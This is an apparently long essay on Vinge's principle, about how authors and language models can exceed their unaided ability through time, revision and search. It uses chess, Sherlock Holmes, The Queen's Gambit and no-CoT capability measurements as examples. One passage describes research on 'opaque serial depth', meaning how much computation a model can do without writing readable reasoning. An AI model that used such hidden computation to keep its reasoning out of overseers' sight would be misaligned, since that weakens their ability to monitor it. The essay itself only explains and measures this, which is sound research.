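# How deliberation, drafting and search let authors and language models exceed their unaided ability

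## Why is it hard to write a mind better than one's own?

Vinge's principle is the claim that one cannot predict exactly what a much smarter agent will do, and so cannot write such a character faithfully. It is named after Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, who ran into the problem as a young author when the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected one of his stories. Writers have long been able to get around it partly, mostly by spending more time on a clever scene than the character spends in it. Similarly, language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now often answer better when they reason first, make several attempts, or search with a check on each step. Whether these methods let an author or a model portray a mind more capable than its own depends on what the principle rules out and what "portray" means.

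### Campbell's letter

Campbell's magazine *Analog* published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966. Olson's summary in *Singularity* says that a secret government laboratory in the story uses a computer to raise a chimpanzee's intelligence to the human level, and the chimp mostly wants to read. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. But *Vinge's Law*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, quotes him recalling that he once tried something similar. Campbell's reply began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

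Vinge advised writers to keep their supermen offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise, or, an option Campbell hadn't mentioned, after they have gone senile. This spares the author from showing the superior mind at full strength. J. D. Beresford had already done much the same in *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), by most accounts the first novel about superhuman intelligence. The writer Ted Chiang discusses it in an essay that (Roughly) Daily excerpts. The novel's prodigy is a boy, and an adult named Challis reports, in some terror, what he concluded from talking to the boy.

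Vinge came to think that the problem affected far more than one story. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations kept leading to minds they could not describe. Ten years later, Vinge told Blaschke in an interview that hard science fiction writers often visibly add something to the setting just to keep it intelligible, such as a force that keeps the superhuman minds out of view.

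### The argument from chess

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the standard argument, using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s.

1. Suppose you play worse chess than Deep Blue, but in any position you can say which move Deep Blue would make.
2. Sit down against any opponent. On each turn, work out where Deep Blue would move, and move there.
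3. Your games are now, move for move, the games Deep Blue would have played, so you get Deep Blue's results.
4. Then you play as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts the first step.

So a weaker player cannot predict the stronger one in every position. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) generalizes the argument in a proof by contradiction: anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make those decisions, and would therefore be as smart as it is.

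The argument shows that a weaker player can't guess every move a stronger player makes, but it doesn't show how often the guesses will be wrong. A weak player may guess most of the moves correctly. Even so, if each guess is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the player will match a whole forty-move game only about one time in eight.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing this argument. The study trained neural networks to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would rate each legal move, then had them play the move they rated highest, without looking ahead. In the smaller test runs, a network with nine million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) picked Stockfish's preferred move in about 63% of positions. The largest network, with 270 million, reached grandmaster level against people online.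 Yet in a tournament among programs it rated 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish it was trained to predict. By the usual Elo formula, a player that far behind would expect to win a little under a tenth of the points. The network predicted Stockfish very well, but its errors still weakened its play. A chess master who looked at the games found occasional tactical mistakes, and Ruoss and colleagues suspect that these do more damage against programs than against people.

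The principle also requires a domain where better play is possible. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* gives tic-tac-toe as the exception. Most adults who have played a few games know the best moves, so a superintelligence could not surprise them with a better strategy. Better play is possible in chess and in geopolitics, and in geopolitics nobody can put firm bounds on what a player might achieve. Most of what a novelist wants a genius character to do, such as intrigue, science and persuasion, is closer to geopolitics than to tic-tac-toe.

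### What the argument leaves open

You can know that someone will succeed without knowing how. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers expected it to win but could not predict its next move. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, went further and argued that a superintelligence would predictably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. In the same way, an author who doesn't know how to win a war can still write that a character won one in a week.

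Filling in the missing moves with plausible guesses doesn't work. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains why with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down your honest probabilities for Deep Blue's next move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your predictions for the two players' next moves are therefore identical, but you should expect Deep Blue to play the better game. If you are playing against Deep Blue and it makes a move you thought unlikely, you should worry, because the move is probably strong for a reason you missed. An unlikely move from RandomBlue should reassure you, because it is probably a bad move picked by chance. A novelist who gives a mastermind whatever sounds like something a mastermind would do is choosing moves the way RandomBlue does, so the character sounds right but lacks a mastermind's ability.

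The chess argument also implicitly assumes that the predictor and the player have the same amount of time. A reader commenting on Arbital's page asks why one couldn't work through Deep Blue's program by hand, on paper, and so get every move exactly right. In principle one could, though it would take an absurdly long time. The argument therefore shows only that you cannot predict a stronger player *while thinking no longer than that player does*. Yampolskiy's proof needs the same qualification.

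Extra computation can make a player much stronger. The tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran included Leela Chess Zero, an engine that pairs a neural network with search. When Leela played the move its network ranked highest, its rating was 2292. Using the network's estimates of who was winning, still without search, it reached 2418. With 400 simulations of how play might continue, it reached 2858. The network was the same for the last two ratings, so the 440-point gain came from the extra computation.

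Novelists usually have more time to think than their characters do. According to Arbital, the science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, though he thought superhumanly intelligent characters were still very hard to write. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. He doubted that speed turns into depth without limit, and did not expect a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand subjective years to produce any human insight. Extra time therefore seems to help an author write a weakly superhuman character, but it may not help at all with a strongly superhuman one. It is hard to say in advance where one kind shades into the other, and an analogy with dogs cannot settle it.

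### Three things "portraying a smarter mind" can mean

People who disagree about Campbell's letter often have different tasks in mind. For example, a novel's heroine might be the greatest chess player who ever lived.

The author can *say that the character is brilliant*. The narrator calls her unbeatable, her rivals despair, and she wins the title. Writing this requires no skill at chess, so Vinge's principle does not apply.

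Or the author can *show brilliant output that readers can check*, such as the moves of the heroine's best game. The moves then have to be good, and a reader with a chess engine can find out whether they are. But checking moves is much easier than inventing them, and the author doesn't have to find them at the board. The author could spend a year on them or take them from an engine. Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human player, was rated 3652 in April 2026 on the list that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites. The principle applies here only if the author must match the heroine unaided and at her speed.

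Or the author can try to *reproduce how the character thinks*, including what she notices first, which lines she never considers, and why the winning idea occurs to her. Vinge's rule about fiction forbids this, because to know how such a character would think, you would have to be that smart yourself. A printed game, however good, doesn't show that the author has succeeded, since a slow search and a sudden insight can lead to the same move.

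The case against Campbell is stronger for describing a superior mind from outside than for putting its thinking on the page. James Wallace Harris, in Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), calls Campbell's verdict silly. Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed, and he had already printed A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, whose characters are superhumanly intelligent. Harris adds Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, where engineered people need less sleep and so get more done, and the film *Gattaca*, where people with selected genes get the better jobs. He is right that these advantages are easy to imagine, because the stories can describe them from outside, by their causes and results. *Flowers for Algernon* is his best example, since Daniel Keyes tells it through the reports that Charlie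 Gordon writes as an operation raises his intelligence, so the thinking itself has to be on the page. But Charlie, as Harris says, only reaches the top of the existing human range, so Keyes had real brilliant people to draw on.

Checkable output is also limited, because somebody has to be able to recognise it as good. People can often do this even when nobody could have produced the output. In an example from Arbital, someone finds a giant alien machine and infers from its well-chosen pipes and superconducting cables that its builders were very intelligent, without knowing what the machine was for. But Yampolskiy also quotes a description of strategies that people would not understand even after a glimpse of them. A novelist who somehow came up with such a strategy would gain nothing by printing it, because readers would take it for noise or a mistake.

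### Unaided ability, in authors and in models

To judge whether extra time lets writers exceed their unaided ability, we need to define that ability. For an author, it is what they write on the first attempt and at the character's own speed, such as a retort composed in the second the character has to deliver it. Aid includes revising that line a week later, or adding a clue to chapter two once chapter twenty needs it.

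For a language model, the definition depends on how the model produces text. A model reads and writes in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, but sometimes a single character. The model in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) was trained only to predict the next character in records of chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Each character was one token, and there were 32 possible characters. This training was enough for the larger of two versions to win 64% of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting, which plays at roughly 1300 Elo.

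A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Sampling means picking one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. If the network gives token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, sampling at temperature *T* picks that token with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Suppose that at *T* = 1 two chess moves have probabilities of 60% and 40%. Lowering the temperature to *T* = 0.1 raises the first to about 98%, so the model plays the more likely move nearly every time.

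Sampling at *T* = 1 from a model that has learned to imitate chess players works the same way as RandomBlue and reproduces the players' blunders. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that, at low temperature, it could sometimes outplay every player in its training data. This is probably because players blunder in different ways, while their good moves tend to coincide, so the most common move in a position is often better than the one any single player would usually make. The result refutes the idea that an imitator can't be better than the best person it imitates, but not Vinge's principle, because the model never had to predict anyone stronger than the players it learned from. Lowering the temperature takes no extra computation, so the gain counts as part of the model's unaided ability, meaning what it produces without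 prior reasoning, resampling or search.

Inference-time computation is the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. A forward pass takes about the same amount of computation whether the next token is trivial or the key step in a proof, and there are formal limits on what one pass can work out. Putting more effort into a hard question therefore means running more passes. There are three main ways to use them. The model can reason first, writing out intermediate steps that it reads back before it answers. It can make many attempts at the whole answer, from which a judge picks the best. Or it can search, building the answer one step at a time while a verifier (a program or another model that judges attempts) selects which partial answers to extend.

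## What do time, revision and hindsight give an author?

An author who wants a character to solve a problem brilliantly has two advantages over the character, and most clever scenes in fiction use both. The author can spend longer on the solution and can choose the problem. Extra time can make the solution better, while choosing the problem mostly makes it look better, because readers see it overcome a difficulty that doesn't seem to have been chosen to suit it.

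### Months of work shown as seconds of thought

In a typical example, the novelist Dan Wells took a few days to think of something his heroine does in seconds. He describes it in *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of the podcast Writing Excuses in which four writers compare their tricks. In his *Bluescreen*, the heroine, a hacker with no combat skills, has to stop two gangs from shooting at each other in the street. Everyone in the story has a computer in their head, and earlier scenes have shown advertisements popping up in people's vision, so she uses the advertising system to blind the gunmen.

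The hosts set their listeners a similar exercise, which is to write down the first solution that comes to mind for a character's problem, spend a week thinking and researching, note every other solution that turns up, and then compare them all. The exercise relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. A writer who has eight ideas in a week can use the best one, and the reader never sees the other seven, but the extra ideas help very little if the writer can't tell which is best.

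Revision can also hide the attempts an author made before finding a character's solution. Mary Robinette Kowal, another of the hosts, often brainstorms on the page in her character's voice, trying one way out of a locked room after another. Early in a book she leaves much of this in, so that readers learn to trust the character's reasoning. Later she cuts steps, so that the character gets to the answer a moment before the reader does. The character then seems to go almost straight to the right idea, although Kowal tried several others first.

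Larry Niven's remark about puzzles that take the author months describes the same trade, and Arbital concludes from it that superhuman speed is easier to depict than superhuman depth. Scholars Online's *The Sherlock Holmes Law* suggests why. Its author knows very little calculus but could still write about someone who glances at an arch and instantly computes the area under it. Everyone knows what such a calculation starts from and what it should produce, so the writer only has to exaggerate the speed.

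The essay contrasts this with a story, possibly apocryphal, about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. A teacher told the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and he gave the answer within seconds. He had noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on all make 101, and that there are fifty such pairs, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. An author who can only imagine very fast addition will never write that scene, because it depends on noticing the pairs.

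The essay concludes that a character can't have a thought the author is unable to have. This is true, but the limit is looser than it seems. An author who struggled with the sum for a month might notice the pairs, and any author today can look the trick up. But looking things up only works for ideas that somebody has already had, and a month of struggling might produce nothing.

### Control over the problem

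In a series of Tumblr posts on writing intelligent characters, which katydee (2014), in *[LINK] Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* announced as recently finished at the end of December 2014, Yudkowsky described three ways an author can use control over the story. In Arbital's summary, the author can plant in an early chapter whatever the solution will need, while the character seems to improvise with whatever is lying around. The author can pick only puzzles the character can solve, so that the character seems ready for anything. The author can also declare that a plan that sounds good works, although plenty of such plans fail in real life.

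An author can most easily choose a puzzle by starting with its solution. In *How does one write a character smarter than oneself?*, a discussion on a writers' question-and-answer site, contributors recommend working backwards from the final revelation or inventing a problem to fit a solution. For example, an author who has just learned that acetone dissolves superglue can have the villain glue the heroine to a chair in a nail salon, with nail-polish remover within reach. She has to think of acetone while stuck to the chair, but the author knew the solution before inventing the problem.

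Yudkowsky claims that time, revision and hindsight allow only a "limited violation" of the rule that characters can't be much smarter than their authors. A character can end up with more intelligence than the author put in through work, but "You cannot get something for nothing." He blames Hollywood's unconvincing geniuses on writers who tried to avoid thinking altogether.

That seems right about planting and picking, because the author still has to find a solution that works. But declaring that a plan works takes no effort. The only limit is whether readers believe it, and a reader who knows the subject may not.

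### How Conan Doyle plotted Sherlock Holmes

Arthur Conan Doyle began the Sherlock Holmes short stories in 1891, in a London consulting room where he waited every day for patients who never came. He always knew the ending before he started a story. He first found the key idea of the case, then concealed it and stressed everything that pointed to some other explanation. Holmes could see through the false explanations because Doyle already knew the true one when he wrote them.

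Wells's favourite example on Writing Excuses shows how much easier it is to work backward from the solution. In "The Red-Headed League", Holmes talks to a man only to see the man's knees, which are dirty because he has been digging a tunnel into the next building. Holmes has to infer the tunnel from the knees, and dirty knees have many possible explanations. If Doyle worked as he described, he started with the tunnel and could choose any of the traces it would leave, such as noise, missing earth, worn tools or dirty clothes.

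Doyle also gave Holmes small deductions, often unrelated to the case, and had him mention other cases that Doyle hadn't written, to give readers a general sense of Holmes's power. For an unwritten case, he needed only a title. He used the title "The Second Stain" years before he had a story to go with it.

Readers sometimes checked Holmes's reasoning. In "The Priory School", he looks at a bicycle track on a moor and says which way the bicycle was going. So many people wrote in to object that Doyle tested the idea on his own bicycle. He had assumed that the way the back wheel's track crosses the front wheel's would show the direction, but he found that it looks the same either way. He then decided that Holmes could have used the depth of the track, since wheels sink further going uphill. A critic in a sporting paper was harsher about "Silver Blaze", a story about a racehorse, saying that half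 the characters would have gone to jail and the rest would have been banned from racing for life. Doyle knew little about racing, and another month of work on the story probably wouldn't have helped, because he didn't know there was anything to look up.

Doyle supplied the ability in these stories and did most of the selecting. He refused to write a Holmes story unless the problem interested him, and the objections came only after publication. His occasional attempts to solve real cases give a rough idea of how much he owed to choosing his own problems. One family asked him about a man who had withdrawn £40, gone to a music hall, changed his clothes at his London hotel and vanished. Doyle reasoned that a man who wanted to hide in London wouldn't have gone to the hotel, and he knew that the big Scottish expresses left at about midnight. He replied that the man was in Glasgow or Edinburgh,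 and the man had in fact gone to Edinburgh.

But when a burglar robbed the inn near Doyle's house, the village constable caught the culprit when Doyle had worked out only that the man was left-handed and had nails in his boots. Doyle chose which of these stories to tell, so we can't work out his success rate from them. He accepted that a practical problem is much harder than one you solve on your own terms. The same difficulty comes up when someone else can question a character live.

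### Borrowed moves in *The Queen's Gambit*

An author can use other people's expertise to write a character with abilities the author lacks. Kowal has dyscalculia, a condition that makes arithmetic very hard, but the heroine of *The Calculating Stars* is a brilliant mathematician. When the heroine explains a formula to Congress, Kowal uses one from a book by the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Elsewhere, she leaves blanks in the manuscript for experts, including astronauts, to fill in. Kowal says this makes the character literally smarter than she is.

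The Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* (2020) borrowed much more. It follows Beth Harmon, an orphan who beats the best Soviet chess players of the 1960s, and its makers knew that chess players would examine the boards. Bruce Pandolfini, a chess teacher who had advised on Walter Tevis's novel, created 92 positions to match situations in the script. In Sportskeeda's *From the 64 squares to Hollywood*, he recalls that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, gave crucial advice on six to eight of them and developed the final game.

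Kasparov explained his method in The World's *Garry Kasparov on how ‘The Queen’s Gambit’ brilliantly moves chess skills* (2020). He started from real games and added continuations he had analysed with a computer. The final game was based on one that Vasyl Ivanchuk and Patrick Wolff played in 1993, and Wolff recognised it and wrote to him right after the release. Pandolfini changed the ending minutes before filming to suit the scene.

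Beth's best game came from two grandmasters, a former world champion, a computer and a chess teacher. The director, Scott Frank, made the final decisions, and Backstage's *‘The Queen’s Gambit’ Chess Consultant on Making Anya Taylor-Joy a Prodigy* quotes Pandolfini calling him "the ultimate decider." Frank, who plays chess for fun, couldn't have judged whether a grandmaster's new move was sound, but experts had already done that, so he could choose whatever made the best scene.

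The show's makers also tried to borrow some of chess players' thinking. In Doggers's article *The Queen's Gambit*, Frank says that Kasparov helped most by getting him inside the heads of chess players, especially the Russians, and by suggesting character ideas and dialogue. Beth's calculations appear on screen as chess pieces moving upside down on a ceiling, and Kasparov confirmed to The World that top players can play without looking at a board. Viewers can see from the image that she is calculating, but not why she rejects one line and trusts another, so studying it would not teach them to play like her.

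### The 2015 "final exam"

Yudkowsky tried drawing on his readers' ability. His novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, or *hpmor*, retells the Harry Potter story with a hero trained in science. At the end of chapter 113, Harry stands naked in a graveyard, holding only his wand, in front of the villain Voldemort and 36 armed followers who will fire if Harry raises it. Yudkowsky gave readers 60 hours, until just after midnight on March 3, 2015, to post a way for Harry to avoid immediate death. If nobody did, they would get "a shorter and sadder ending."

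The rules excluded most of the easy solutions. Nobody was coming to rescue Harry, he could use only powers that the story had already shown, and no argument could make Voldemort good. Yudkowsky cited Vinge's principle to explain a further rule, that readers couldn't propose that Harry talk Voldemort into letting him go unless they could work out what he should say. Harry was allowed to think of anything a reader could explain exactly how to do.

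Harry had about a minute, so each reader had 3,600 times as long, and many readers took part. Yudkowsky advised them to work alone, without reading the other submissions. That probably made the attempts more varied, since people who have seen a popular answer tend to produce variations on it.

In the published escape, Harry keeps Voldemort talking while he uses wordless magic that Voldemort doesn't know about. It lets him transform part of an object, which other wizards can't do. He turns a speck of his wand's tip into a thread less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, loops it around the followers' necks and Voldemort's wrists, changes it into carbon nanotubes, and shrinks it.

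Yudkowsky probably had the escape ready, so the crowd may not deserve all the credit for it. He had scheduled the next chapter for ten hours after the deadline, and he had put the necessary magic into the book long before. He also decided what counted as a viable solution. The readers had to find a way out of a situation that he had presumably designed to have one. They knew that a solution existed and that the story so far contained everything they needed, which is a big help that people trying to escape from real danger don't have.

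### How Vinge revised

Vernor Vinge, whose principle seems to forbid all this, was an unusually methodical reviser. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, his notes on the making of his 1992 novel, he explains that he began a line with a caret (^) if he didn't want it printed. These hidden comments made up about a quarter of the manuscript, and he labelled them so that he could find them with a search program. CHK marked something to verify, INCON a possible inconsistency, PRO a change to make later in the story, and RETRO a change to make earlier. When a late chapter needed something the book hadn't set up, he could write a RETRO note and go back.

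Consultants also added comments under their initials, and some of the notes turned into conversations. He used calendar software to keep the order of events straight, arbitrarily starting the story on June 23, 15988.

Vinge told Publishers Weekly in 2011 that he saved his manuscript after every session in a revision control system, a program that records each version of a file. He imagined turning the record into a video, with every small block of the novel coloured by how recently he had changed it. Viewers would see the story grow, with "flickering little changes in past writing" and waves of colour whenever he revised the whole book. Because he went back to change earlier passages, some of the sentences in chapter two may be the last ones he wrote.

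Small changes weren't always enough. In the first version of one of the novel's two plots, the heroine, Ravna, was a secret agent working against a warlike empire. Vinge had written a long stretch before he decided it was unacceptably weak. He salvaged what he could, gave Ravna a different job, and rewrote the scenes. He also reworked her companion Pham, which gave him a direct witness to the nature of the Powers, the novel's superhuman minds. Years of revision gave Vinge a better view of the Powers, but he still couldn't think like one, so he relied on a witness, much as Beresford had used Challis to report on his prodigy in 1911.

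### What chess shows about thinking time

All these examples come from people who succeeded, so they can't show how much authors gain from time on average. That gain is hard to measure for novels because no program can reliably rate a plot twist. In chess, researchers can compare each move with the one a strong engine would play.

*Intuition in chess* describes a 2012 experiment in which Moxley and colleagues gave players of different strengths five minutes to think about a position, then compared each player's first proposed move with their final choice. In complex positions, players at all levels tended to improve on their first idea. Stronger players already had better first ideas, so the extra time did not cancel out the difference in skill.

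*Intuition in chess* points out that players in such experiments usually look around the position for a while before they propose a move. This took 3.1 minutes on average in one earlier study and 2.3 in another. The "first idea" therefore already reflected some thought, and the experiment measured only what further thought added to it. The gap between a five-second answer and a five-minute one is probably larger.

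*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* found that the longer players in real games spent on a move, the less likely they were to choose the move the engine ranked highest. This is more likely because players think longest about the hardest positions, and often still get them wrong, than because thinking makes them play worse.

Some evidence supports this explanation. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that players spent about eight seconds longer on a reply for each extra minute their opponent had spent on the previous move. This fits the idea that both players slow down in the same difficult positions, though a long think may also produce a more surprising move. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) studied fast online games in which strong players had one to ten minutes on the clock. Their average thinking time generally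 fell as the gap between the best move and the alternatives grew. They thought longest when the gap was only about a tenth of a pawn. In such positions, a player can easily miss the move an engine ranks first and lose almost nothing by it.

Near-ties can't fully explain why longer thinking went with worse moves. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* also measured how much value each move gave away, which gives near-misses little weight, and the pattern remained. In some of those positions, the choice must have been both difficult and consequential. Because the players chose when to think longer, the game records can't show how they would have played with less thought. Moxley's experiment is better evidence on that question because it compares the same player's earlier and later choices in the same position.

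How much a player gains from more thinking also depends on the type of problem. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) gave players both strategic positions, which call for a long-term plan, and tactical ones, where a short sequence of moves decides the outcome. Players made a quick choice, then listed other candidate moves, and then gave their best choice. The weaker players had more trouble with tactics than with strategy, especially under time pressure. A tactical problem usually has a definite answer that can be found by working through the moves, so it makes sense that time would matter more there. An author writing a detective's deduction faces a more tactical problem than one writing a plan to win a war.

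Extra time helps less when the first idea is already the best one a person is likely to have. The same experiment tested the theory that experts think of only a few options and usually take the first. In the original study, the first move that came to mind tended to be better than later ones, but when Raab et al. repeated it with slightly weaker players, who were still experts, the first move had no clear advantage. So a very strong player may gain little by listing more moves, while a somewhat weaker one has more reason to keep going. Similarly, an author may gain little by looking past their first idea on a subject they know well, but more on a subject far outside their knowledge, provided they can tell a good idea from a bad one.

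Good chess players seem to know roughly when to stop thinking and move. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* found that people tend to think longer where thinking is worth more. According to *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, experts deliberate even when they have less than a minute, and better players vary their time per move more. They play familiar openings quickly and save their time for the middle of the game.

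Vinge spent his time unevenly too. On the Tor/Forge Blog, he estimated that Ravna's half of *A Fire Upon the Deep* took about two thirds of his revision time. The other half, about a species of pack-minded aliens, had gone smoothly from the start. He thought the two halves ended up equally intriguing, but Ravna's needed the extra revision to get there. In an earlier version, she was a secret agent in a plot that Vinge thought too weak to publish.

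## How much can a language model do without deliberating?

We can measure how much reasoning, resampling or search helps a language model only if we know how well it does without them. Theorists have shown that there are limits to what a model can work out in one forward pass, and researchers have measured how well models do when they have to answer immediately.

### A fixed number of steps

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from the positions before it and processes it. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer gives the probabilities for the next token. Raschka, who writes books on how language models work, describes a small open model called Nanbeige4.2-3B that runs the text through its 22 layers twice, for a total of 44 rounds. It uses the same 44 rounds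 to predict the next token whether it is continuing "The capital of France is" or a sum with ten-digit numbers.

The positions work in parallel but the layers work in sequence, so a longer question gives the model more work side by side and hardly any more steps in a row. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest computation a model can do without writing down an intermediate step that people could read. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* puts its length at roughly

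*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *n* + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers the network holds at each position, and *n* is the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per position and 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160 operations in a row. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. The operations are tiny, such as adding two numbers, so one step of what a person would call reasoning can use up many of them.

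Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that if the numbers inside a transformer have limited precision, then in one pass it can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input gets. The circuit may grow wider for longer inputs but not deeper, and each of its parts only counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the total with a threshold.

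The shell game is probably outside this class. Suppose someone puts a different coin under each of five cups and swaps cups a thousand times. A person can follow the coins easily, if slowly, by updating their positions after each swap. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that this kind of tracking is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get slightly deeper as the input grows. Complexity theorists generally believe, but have not proved, that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can follow five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps in a single pass. With four cups, a shortcut needs only a fixed number of rounds.

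Chess has the same difficulty. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that working out the position from a list of moves, each written as a starting square and a destination, is as hard as tracking five shuffled objects. Yet the model trained on game records that beat Stockfish's weakest setting evidently kept track of the board fairly well. That is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to long enough inputs, because chess games are short. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) warns for the same reason against using the theorem to explain mistakes on short inputs. The theorem shows that a limit exists, but finding it for a particular model takes experiments.

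### What models can answer at once

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the broadest experiment so far. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), both made by OpenAI. "No-CoT" means without a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The team used prompts and restrictions on the output to block this reasoning. The questions came from 43 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

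They measured a question's difficulty by how long it takes a person with a calculator, paper and pencil. For some benchmarks they had recorded times, and for others they ran small trials. For the rest they asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to estimate the time. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which in its simplest form is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* ln *t* − *a*)),

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer to a question that takes a person time *t*. The constants *a* and *b* are whatever values fit the model's results best. The curve falls as questions get longer, and it crosses 50% where ln *t* = *a*/*b*. That value of *t* is the model's 50% time horizon.

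Without reasoning, GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, though this estimate is very uncertain (the interval runs from about 50 seconds to an hour). Since 2019, the best models' horizon without reasoning had doubled about every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691), while horizons with reasoning allowed had grown about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty without human times, by counting the fewest reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve each question. On that scale, GPT-5.5 solved half the questions that needed about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). The two growth rates are similar enough that errors in the estimated human solving times are unlikely to explain the growth. Some of it could come from better recall of facts, since the benchmarks include questions that need little reasoning.

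The horizon is a lower bound on what the models can do without deliberating. A model trained to reason before answering may underperform when it has to answer immediately, and a better prompt might improve its results. The test also doesn't measure what a model could work out while writing text that isn't openly reasoning.

In September 2026, the team ran most of the same questions on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with the earlier figure of three minutes. The team's earlier trend had suggested about seven minutes by 2028. Without reasoning, Astra solved 78% of the chess puzzles, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5, but only 31% of the sudokus and 24% of the crossword clues.

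The new estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few hard questions to show where its performance drops. Fitted to the short-answer questions alone, the curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which brought the horizon down to 19 minutes. The assumption is reasonable, but the estimate depends heavily on it. The 19-minute horizon is also the task length at which Astra fails half the time, and the same curve puts its 80% horizon at only a minute and a half.

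An informal test by Subramani shows why these minutes shouldn't be taken literally. Astra had to name a chemical element without reasoning first, which meant recalling which inventor Belgrade's airport honours, counting the letters in his surname, and picking the element with that atomic number. It was right every time. Replacing "Belgrade" with a description of it as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube lowered accuracy to 70%. Then replacing "the Danube" with the longest river through Ulm lowered it to 62%, and replacing "Ulm" with Albert Einstein's birthplace lowered it to 20%. Subramani thinks people who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. Such questions are especially hard to answer without reasoning because each fact depends on the one before, whereas a question that takes a person half an hour may consist largely of work that a network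 can do in parallel.

Having more layers probably explains little of Astra's improvement. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra runs text through some of its layers more than once, as Nanbeige does. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So models of similar depth can differ enormously in what they work out in one pass. Subramani suspects that looping helps more than the depth figure suggests, because the model can look up facts in its early layers a second time.

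### Tokens that mean nothing

A model can also solve more problems without reasoning in words if it has more tokens to process before it answers. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition math problems and made it answer immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when he put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. A string of dots worked about as well, as did 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text.

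A reader suggested that the prompt might have raised accuracy simply by leading the model to predict a correct answer. Greenblatt checked by promising the filler and then leaving it out. Accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as without filler, so the tokens themselves must have helped. GPT-4 and other older models showed no measurable gain from them. Astra, which started from 77% on a similar set of problems, gained about 12 points when given 500 numbers as filler.

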